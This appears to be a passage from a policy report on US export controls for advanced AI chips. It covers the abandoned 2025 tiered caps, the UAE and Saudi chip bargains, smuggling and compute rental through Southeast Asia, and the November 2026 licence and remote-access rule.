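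**Israel** seems to have paid more attention to what Washington might want in return. At a meeting attended by several ministries, one speaker blamed the country's ranking on a lack of American trust in its cyber and security arrangements and urged officials to use the 120 days before the compliance date to improve that ranking (Calcalist).

The Gulf states had the money and energy for data centres far larger than the caps allowed, but their governments do not appear to have made any official public protest. They may have preferred to deal privately with the incoming administration, which later negotiated large chip deals with them. India objected.

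None of these governments publicly threatened to ignore the rule or to buy Chinese chips instead. They had little reason to, since the caps did not yet apply and a new president was about to take office.

### Did any state seek the alignment agreement?

No government is publicly known to have signed an agreement to double its cap, or to have formally applied for one, before the rule was dropped. Israel probably came closest. Under an earlier government, it had signed a memorandum with the United States promising cooperation on data security in research, export restrictions and investment monitoring, which overlaps with what an alignment agreement would have required. The two countries had also begun work on an agreement to share AI and quantum technology, but that government fell before it could sign. In February 2025, Israeli finance ministry officials were discussing "the required arrangements",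 according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* (2025). These may have included an alignment agreement, but the article does not specify.

A Polish member of parliament asked what the government had done to raise the cap to 100,000, and whether it had prepared any controls that might reassure Washington. Standerski's reply of 9 March lists meetings and protests but mentions neither an application nor new controls. Another member asked whether the limit might be due to Poland's failure to pass a law excluding high-risk technology suppliers. In that reply, Standerski (2025) defends Poland's record on cybersecurity and does not mention such suppliers.

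Poland had good reasons to want tier 1 status rather than a doubled cap. It was using so little of its original allowance that doubling it would have brought no benefit for years. Signing for the doubled cap might also have looked like accepting second-tier status. Talks with the new administration were due to continue until mid-May (Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025)), so a government that waited might get better terms without giving anything in return, as in fact happened.

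The lack of applicants is therefore weak evidence about whether the offer would have worked once the caps began to limit chip purchases. Four months is also a short time to negotiate an agreement on export controls, energy and security, especially during a change of government in Washington.

### Would the caps have driven buyers away?

Critics expected tier 2 countries to look for alternatives to American technology. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that they would first try to move into tier 1, which fits the European and Swiss lobbying. But it also warned that some might jointly build a "Third Way", mid-level AI technology that would not match American products but would give them some independence from Washington. The United States would then risk gradually losing control over these countries rather than facing open rebellion. The essay also suggested that the control on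 weights might push developers towards open models, because it did not cover published weights. John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution in January 2025, likewise expected the rule to encourage alternatives to American suppliers.

Chipmakers made a similar argument, though they had a commercial interest in it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent a message to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on American AI (ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*).

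This forecast depends on which countries the cap would have restricted. A cap of 49,400 H100s in each of 120 countries adds up to almost 6 million, over a third of the world's capacity in the Stanford index. But most of those countries would never have used their share, and they could not have sold it. The cap would have restricted the few countries planning very large data centres. Because Chinese chips were so scarce, those countries would more likely have turned to Chinese open-weight models.

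The administration argued that the rule would let American technology spread while keeping frontier training in the United States and its close partners. It also said the rule would prevent smuggling and stop countries of concern from training advanced models on chips sold elsewhere. A cap limits how many chips smugglers can obtain through any one country, but it doesn't show where those chips go, and even 5,000 diverted chips would be useful to a Chinese developer. The reporting duties on approved companies addressed diversion more directly.

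A second argument for the caps is that they gave the United States bargaining power. Before January 2025, Poland could buy AI chips freely, so Washington could not offer it permission to buy more. The rule turned access into something the United States could trade for better export controls, much as in Gruber's account of strong states that remove the status quo as an option. However, most governments responded by asking for an exemption, and the United States gave up the caps before receiving anything in return.

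The US soon obtained some alignment from the EU by other means. In the trade deal the two sides detailed in August 2025, the EU planned to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and agreed to security standards meant to stop technology leaking to "destinations of concern" (Bermingham (2025), in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*). The deal applied to the EU as a whole rather than splitting it into tiers. But the EU signed it under the threat of high tariffs on its exports, so the deal doesn't show that Europe would have offered the same in exchange for chips alone.

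### Withdrawal, and what the episode can test

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, saying the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Officials had also called the tiers "unenforceable" and were considering agreements with individual governments instead (Calcalist). The European Commission welcomed the decision.

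Foreign protest may have helped end the rule, but it is hard to say how much. Nvidia, Microsoft and the American chip industry's trade association had also opposed it, and the new administration had its own reasons to discard a predecessor's policy. In February, weeks after the European protests became public, the administration was still upholding the limits on Israel, so those protests were evidently not enough on their own.

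The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, accepted that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but found that the decision not to enforce was a rule that Congress could review (Pillsbury). BIS rescinded the caps, the small-order exemption, the data centre approvals and the control on model weights, effective 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It replaced them with narrower licence requirements aimed at remote access and at countries where it saw a high risk of diversion. In the new rule, BIS acknowledged that the old one "has never been enforced" (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

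No government or company ever had to obey the caps, so the episode provides no evidence about whether imposed terms lead to compliance or evasion. A low rate of violations would not be such evidence, and neither is the fact that tier-2 countries kept buying Nvidia chips. Countries that have since turned to Chinese models or built their own don't confirm the CSIS forecast either, because the caps never kept any chips from them. At most, the announcement may have reduced their trust in American supply, and later American decisions could have done the same.

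Researchers could still test whether buyers stockpiled chips in anticipation of the rule. Many tier-2 buyers needed no licence before 15 May 2025, which gave them a reason to order early. If they did, shipments to tier-2 countries should have risen faster than shipments to tier-1 countries between January and May, then fallen back after the withdrawal. Global demand was growing quickly at the time, so a rise in tier-2 shipments alone would be weaker evidence than a difference between the tiers.

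If the rule had been enforced, comparing companies within the EU could have separated the effect of the caps from the effects of wealth and friendship with Washington better than most chip cases can. EU members share a market and most of their trade law, and the rule would have put ten of them under one set of terms and seventeen under another. BIS did not choose the groups at random, since the seventeen were mostly newer and poorer members. But they also included Austria, Luxembourg and Portugal, whose companies could have been compared with those in Belgium or Spain.

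## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: chips in exchange for investment and alignment

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia preferred bargaining to public protest, and they had more to offer than most buyers: cheap energy, fast construction and some of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds. The UAE has got further than Saudi Arabia. Its main AI company promised to drop its Chinese suppliers, its government pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and in July 2026 it received export terms that no other Middle Eastern state has. Of all the chip arrangements, the UAE's comes closest to strategic integration, because a breach would endanger those investments and a military partnership as well as the chips.

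### How the bargain began

G42, the UAE's leading AI company, is based in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, the chairman of its sovereign wealth fund and a brother of its president, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In most countries a government may not know what local firms do with their chips, but the UAE could hardly excuse a breach by G42 as the work of a private firm when its own national security adviser chairs the company.

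In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips beyond arms-embargoed countries to groups D:1 and D:4. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4, which lists countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Neither had any say in the change. BIS presumed approval for exports to these groups, but its officials could still delay licences or attach conditions, which gave them bargaining power. The rule's stated purpose, in the Federal Register (2023), was to keep China from using advanced chips to overtake the American military.

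American officials worried about G42 because it did so much business with Chinese companies. In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi to assess Sheikh Tahnoon, and the assessment became a diplomatic back channel. NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that G42 responded to American concerns by removing Huawei equipment and strengthening its compliance procedures. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

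Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies backed the deal with binding security assurances to the US and UAE governments. The Biden administration had reportedly brokered the deal to keep China out of the region's technology sector, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*. When US officials later let Microsoft ship chips to a facility in the UAE, they planned to bar Chinese officials and anyone under sanctions from using the facility.

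### The May 2025 framework and the wait for chips

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, just after his administration dropped the January caps. The United States and the UAE signed a framework for cooperation on AI and announced a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which The Cipher Brief describes as the largest AI campus outside the United States. The White House said the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion". The UAE also agreed to make matching investments in American data centres.

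If the partners ever finished the campus, it would have the computing power of about 4 million H100s, nearly a quarter of the world total in the Stanford index. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, the 5-gigawatt campus would hold 1.75 million Blackwell chips, each doing a little over twice the arithmetic of an H100.

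But in July 2025 the Commerce Department was still withholding approval for the chips, and US officials were debating whether to sell directly to G42, a company that Sheikh Tahnoon controlled (Middle East Eye). G42 was due to get about a fifth of the chips, with most of the rest going to American companies. TradingView's *US and UAE Nvidia Deal Hits Security Roadblock* reported that G42 had agreed to cut its links with Chinese partners such as Huawei and to build a data centre in the United States for each one it ran at home. The Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

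In November 2025 the department authorised up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. Both had to accept "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 had asked for 100,000 chips a year, but the chips it was allowed were still equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, well above the basic three-year cap that the January 2025 rule would have set for the whole of the UAE.

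According to Just Security, only a first batch of chips, of undisclosed size, had reached G42 by July 2026. US officials therefore held back most of what the UAE wanted for more than a year after signing the framework, much as the IMF holds back loan money. The delay was partly strategic and partly due to quarrels between US agencies.

### What the July 2026 rule allows

The war with Iran broke the deadlock. Emirati leaders had lobbied Washington not to start it, but they joined in after Iranian drones and missiles hit their country. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. After the war began, Emirati officials went directly to the White House to ask again for better export status. They pointed to India, whose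 trade status improved after the United States named it a Major Defense Partner in 2016. The UAE had received the same title in 2024.

On 10 July 2026 BIS took the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and put it in A:5, the group for America's closest export control partners. Since BIS was enforcing its chip licence requirement only for D:1, D:4 and D:5, this change alone would have let every Emirati company without a Chinese parent import advanced chips freely. BIS prevented that by keeping the requirement for the UAE and listing exceptions. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets them out:

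| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Further terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 | Must then be US companies or apply again |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
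| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor in AI | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Any other company | Yes | May ask to join the list; officials decide within 30 days |

A shipment is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The purchaser and any middlemen don't have to be, according to a legal article on Mondaq. Other American restrictions still apply, such as those on military uses and on Chinese-owned buyers. Government agencies and the eight American companies also gained easier access to some military and dual-use goods, but G42 and Core42 did not.

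G42's approval lasts 270 days. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline, they must apply to keep their status. The binding text ends the approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and doesn't mention nationality.

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know what G42 would have to do to become a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export control experts had never seen such a condition. G42 might only have to register in a US state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to Americans. It might also be able to put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. Before the rule, Emirati officials had indicated that G42 would become mostly American-owned, and the company has held exploratory talks about selling a majority interest.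 By November, it was saying only that it already had American shareholders and subsidiaries and was reviewing its options.

A full sale of G42 would be a very large concession. To keep its supply of chips, the UAE would give up control of a company it has presented as proof that a firm from outside the United States and China can be a major force in AI.

The US chip rule of November 2026 kept this arrangement in place. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, except in transactions involving only pre-approved entities, according to Holland & Knight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the UAE is not one of them. But the rule's new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies apply worldwide. BIS lists them among the restrictions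 that the July approvals do not override, so G42 must follow them too.

### Saudi Arabia's smaller deal

Saudi Arabia began from a similar position. Its chip buyer, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Washington announced its approval of 35,000 chips for Humain during the crown prince's visit in November 2025. According to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, Humain expects to need 400,000 over four years, so the approval covers less than a tenth of its plans. The company had mentioned 600,000 over three years in an earlier press release.

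Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them. It is also building ties with American customers. It led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, a Californian maker of video-generating models, which agreed to move some of its computing to Saudi Arabia. In October 2026 Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, of which 50 are for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

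Saudi promises about Chinese equipment are vaguer than G42's. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a state-owned manufacturing company, said the company would divest from China if the United States asked. The Saudi government does not appear to have published a broader commitment. The security conditions on Humain's chips may include one, but they are not public.

Neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel shared in the July upgrade, as Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes. Humain still needs a licence for each shipment, although its deal had looked almost identical to G42's eight months earlier.

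### What is known about compliance

No public case shows that AI chips supplied under these agreements reached China or served a forbidden customer there. But very few chips had arrived before July 2026, and outsiders have little chance of discovering a breach. Neither government appears to have published the May 2025 framework in full, the licence conditions of November 2025 or any audit of G42's data centres. In 2024 the UAE blocked US congressional staff from meeting G42, according to *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*, a Reuters report reposted by WebJosh.

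Some safeguards exist. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE. It says it works closely with the local authorities and calls their controls on sensitive trade a regional model. In February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to develop an "enhanced assurance framework" for securing American chips in its data centres (The National (2026)), but the announcement did not show that such a system was already working.

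Reports conflict on whether G42 removed its Huawei equipment after American pressure in 2023. If it had, it should not have needed to agree in mid-2025 to separate from Huawei. Career officials at the Commerce Department also warned in 2025 against loosening controls on the UAE, according to three former officials and two other people cited in Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. Mail.ru's *Politico*, a fuller account in Russian, adds that the staff reports described G42 as using Huawei equipment and services and relying on systems that outsiders could get into. G42 may have removed the equipment only from the sites that would hold American chips, or the officials may have relied on old information.

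The most serious allegation, reported by the Financial Times, is that technology passed from G42 to Huawei and then to the Chinese military, which used it to improve air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, describes components for the missiles' targeting and flight systems. If the report is right, it is evidence about whether G42 could be trusted at the time. But the allegation does not involve AI chips, so it doesn't show whether G42 has kept the terms attached to Nvidia's chips.

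In an August 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cites intercepted messages in which China reportedly planned to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. Such a plan would not require G42's consent. Warren also notes that the UAE, unlike every other country in A:5, belongs to none of the international export control groups and has not tried to join one. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, other members of Congress complain that BIS has shown no evidence of a lower risk of diversion.

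The Khan network and Iranian buyers both used the UAE as a trading hub, which adds to the concern. One of Politico's sources calls the country by far the main route for diverting sensitive American technology in the Middle East. Small traders probably account for much of that business, and the July rule still requires them to get a licence for advanced chips. G42 poses a different risk, because it would have trouble hiding the loss of thousands of chips from a well-known data centre but could rent computing power to a customer it shouldn't serve.

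American officials now have fewer ways to check for this. Just Security argues that the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centres came from conditions in the export licences, which the approved companies no longer need. The November rule restored a limit on Chinese companies and required exporters to ask data centres about their customers. But the rule relies heavily on what the data centres report, whereas licensing let BIS ask its own questions before the chips were shipped.

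### Did the investment change what the UAE wants?

One explanation for the UAE's behaviour is that the deal gave it new interests, as Hirschman's argument about trade implies it would. Microsoft owns shares in G42, American companies are building in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati money is going into American data centres.

The best evidence for this view comes from 2023 and 2024. The UAE was already rich and hosted American forces, and neither changed much in those years. But G42 began to replace its Chinese suppliers after the United States introduced the licence requirement and raised its concerns. It probably would not have done so for commercial reasons alone, because Chinese equipment was available and often cheaper.

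G42 announced its break with Chinese hardware about four months before Microsoft invested, so the sequence does not show that shared investment caused the change. The prospect of American chips, and the fear of losing them, seem to have been enough to prompt it. The investment may have made the change harder to reverse, but nobody can test that until G42 has a strong reason to return to Chinese hardware.

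The second explanation is that the UAE got good terms because it was wealthy and useful to the American military. This fits the events of July 2026 better. Emirati officials had asked for the upgrade for years, and G42's concessions on China had not been enough to win it. They got it once their pilots were fighting alongside Americans. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) justifies the new status mainly by the UAE's support in the war and its position as a defence partner. It also mentions the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, but gives no details of what had improved.

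Neither money nor military support alone explains the upgrade. Saudi Arabia is at least as rich in oil and has also promised large investments, but it still needs licences. Israel fought Iran alongside the United States and got no upgrade either. The UAE was unusual in combining military help with a huge investment pledge and several years of talks about G42. Three countries that differ in so many ways are too few to show which of these mattered most.

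The UAE may also have won better terms by investing in a Trump family business. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the family or the company. There is no public proof that the payment bought better terms, and the long delay in 2025 would be odd if it had. If the payment did help, other governments could learn little from the UAE about how to negotiate over chips.

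These explanations mostly concern why the UAE got good terms, not whether it complies with them. A state that wants American protection from Iran has strong reasons to comply with almost any chip deal. The war therefore makes Emirati compliance more likely, but it also makes it harder to attribute that compliance to the deal.

The UAE has kept some of its alternatives. MGX recently increased its investment in a Paris data centre whose main customer is the French developer Mistral, which Just Security interprets as a wish to keep options outside the American and Chinese industries. Just Security also finds no visible Emirati concession on relations with China or Russia in return for the July rule. The UAE also joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, which the UAE Embassy described as a shared commitment to trusted partnerships. So far the UAE has hedged with French technology,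 which is unlikely to alarm Washington, and G42 has publicly moved away from Chinese suppliers.

### Who has leverage over whom?

Just Security criticises the deal, arguing that the United States gave up control over computing power, one of its most valuable assets, for very little, and that the UAE will have more influence over American AI policy. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals* adds that American companies could build large data centres in many allied countries that are more reliable.

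The UAE could use this influence without breaking any rule. If American developers come to depend on Abu Dhabi for a large share of their computing power, they will lobby against penalties on the UAE. Emirati officials could also slow their investments in the United States or delay permits for the next part of the campus. EnterpriseAM notes that the need for military bases in the UAE has grown since the war began. That gives US officials another reason to overlook a minor breach. Strategic integration therefore discourages the United States from punishing a breach, even though it also gives the UAE more to lose by committing one.

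For now, the United States has the stronger position on chips, because a full-sized Abu Dhabi campus would need more than four times Huawei's 2026 output.

The war has also made the UAE a less attractive place to build data centres. Amazon's servers there and in Bahrain went offline in early March after Iranian attacks and were still down in July. Just Security reports a model of how fighting affects data centre costs, which assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States, even though building in the UAE was slightly faster before the war. American companies that could build in either country would therefore not depend much on Abu Dhabi.

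The deadline on G42's approval gives the United States its clearest remaining leverage. If G42 has not become a US company by 6 April 2027, BIS can refuse to renew the approval and go back to licensing each shipment, with whatever security conditions it wants. But if the war is still going on, the United States would be penalising the UAE's flagship company while relying on the Emirati government for bases and air support. Emirati officials presumably know this, which may be why G42 has been slow to say what kind of company it will become.

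## Chip diversion through Southeast Asia and the US licence rule of November 2026

While G42 waited more than a year for licensed chips, data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand could buy the same chips without a licence. They were not allowed to pass the chips on to China or Chinese-owned companies, but many reached China anyway. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for all three countries, as well as Indonesia and Brazil.

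### How many chips reach China

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that come to light. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an early estimate from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), models two routes. Shell companies in third countries re-export small batches bought from resellers, and cloud companies serving as fronts buy large orders and re-export part of them. The median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

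Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much AI computing power had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. The first starts with the publicly alleged cases, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then subtracts an allowance for false or exaggerated allegations and adds a much larger one for undetected smuggling, which gives 530,000. The larger adjustment uses Epoch AI's central guess that a quarter of diverted computing power becomes public, which is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amounts they handle, and gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

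Epoch AI converted the main estimates to H100-equivalents:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

These figures are less independent than their agreement suggests. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI's count of sellers also draws partly on CNAS. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and no court has yet established what happened in either.

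Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Exporters have a reason to hide these chips from customs, but importers in China have little reason to do so because China does not ban their sale. At the prices alleged in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling, and two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

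Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its total is a minimum.

### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

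The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with it, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. The indictment explicitly states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and Epoch AI infers from other passages that at least half of the $2.5 billion of technology did. Smaller cases rest on firmer evidence. In one, a plea agreement covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

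In February 2025 Singapore charged three people with fraud in connection with servers worth $390 million. It charged them under its own law, not with breaching American export controls.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, would fit the second route in the CNAS model if the allegations against it are true. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, went to China. C4ADS describes an opaque chain of owners who may have Chinese ties.

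American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Singapore's police and customs service opened their own investigation in February 2025, over possible false declarations in server purchases. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records that May, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

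BIS waited another 17 months before adding Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. By then a scandal over a former Megaspeed executive's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive had made the delay embarrassing. Megaspeed says that it complies with US export controls and that the executive left in August 2025 (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). In the listing, BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

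The practical effect of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that it would hardly matter, because BIS had left out a designation that extends the blacklist to foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that the worldwide foreign direct product rule already covers those chips, and that BIS will now deny Megaspeed's licence applications by default.

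All of these cases involve companies or private individuals, and none includes an allegation that a government in the region arranged diversion, so the public evidence points to evasion by firms. The firms had a strong financial incentive. CNAS estimated the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases at $140 million, compared with an annual BIS enforcement budget of $55 million.

### Renting chips, and buying them through subsidiaries

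Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, used the data to build models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Their company had previously signed its rental agreement through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its checks, the Malaysian operator asked the company to register in Malaysia instead, Tom's Hardware reports.

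Renting computing capacity abroad was largely legal for Chinese companies. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) likewise says that Chinese companies had been able to rent capacity abroad. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate.

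Renting may well matter more to Southeast Asian governments than smuggling, because legitimate investment depends on it. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, expected the region to host about three-quarters of the AI computing power that China uses abroad by the end of 2026. In Thailand, projects linked to China make up 38.4% of approved data centre capacity, according to an estimate by the bank OCBC in a Thai-language HeadTopics report (2026). That share includes projects that are Chinese-owned and projects whose main customers are Chinese companies.

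BIS now claims that some of this renting was never legal. It says in the preamble to the November rule that an older control always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it asks companies that violated that control to report themselves (Holland & Knight). Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to do so. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*).

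One weakness of imposed terms, as the dispute shows, is that the leading state can reinterpret them on its own, so a Malaysian data centre that relied on the published advice may learn that Washington now counts serving its largest customer as a violation. Negotiated terms can be ambiguous too, but the weaker state at least has some standing to argue about what they mean.

Chinese companies also bought chips outright through subsidiaries abroad. US rules had required licences for such purchases since November 2023, but when the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January caps, it became unclear whether the older requirement still applied. Under the guidance of May 2026, it did. HeadTopics reports that one industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone to such subsidiaries in the meantime. The guidance did not require the owners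 to stop using those chips. Whether the purchases count as evasion depends on what the law was during that year, which even specialists found hard to determine.

### Diversion where chips were plentiful

Between May 2025 and November 2026, ordinary companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand could buy as many advanced chips as Nvidia would sell them. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling into China by all routes still tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. This suggests that states and their companies don't evade terms simply because the terms deny them something they want, since these three countries should then have had little evasion.

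In April 2025 the United States tightened its terms for China by restricting the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled into China in about the next three months. Smugglers were attracted by the high prices that Chinese buyers would pay. One broker in Epoch AI's list handled a $103 million order for servers worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's prices.

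The claim that imposed terms cause evasion needs to specify who is evading and what was imposed on them. China never agreed to the US ban on chip sales to it, and that ban created the price premium that makes smuggling profitable. Southeast Asian governments had not agreed to the ban on re-exports either. But the companies that broke the re-export ban were not short of chips, and the chance to double their money explains the trade better than resentment over how their own country was treated.

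Negotiated terms would not necessarily have worked better. A trader with a buyer in Shenzhen has the same motive to divert chips whether or not Malaysia has signed an agreement. Negotiation might have brought more help from customs officers and company registries, where a government's willingness to cooperate matters. But Singapore investigated suspected offenders without any chip deal.

Buying without a licence probably made diversion easier, since BIS had no chance to question the buyer before the chips left. But a licence requirement is not enough to stop diversion. One of the routes C4ADS found ran through Vietnam, which had been under the requirement since November 2023 as a country in group D:1.

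BIS chose the five countries covered by the new rule for their high risk of diversion, which brings back the selection problem. Future data will therefore probably show more smuggling in countries that need licences, however well the rule works. If it does work, the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures should shrink in 2027, and no similar gap should open in the figures for India, which also appears among the C4ADS routes but is not one of the five.

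### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that US agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

Anyone sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter files reports. An exporter can therefore supply a Microsoft data centre outside Bangkok without a licence, but needs one to supply a Thai competitor. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) notes that this could give American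 cloud companies an advantage. Like the January 2025 rule, the requirement makes it easier for a country to host many chips than for its own companies to own them.

**A limit on remote access.** This part applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence for chips if they know that the data centre receiving them provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Since an H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, the threshold comes to

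12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

About 330 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would reach the limit, which is low enough to apply to clusters far too small for frontier training. BIS reviews licence applications case by case and does not presume denial.

BIS also tried to close loopholes. It adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between two linked buildings. It counts indirect access, such as when a non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company. Exporters have to find out how a data centre checks its customers, and if the data centre cannot or will not explain, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Chips already installed can come under the rule if the operator later rents them to different customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)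 explains.

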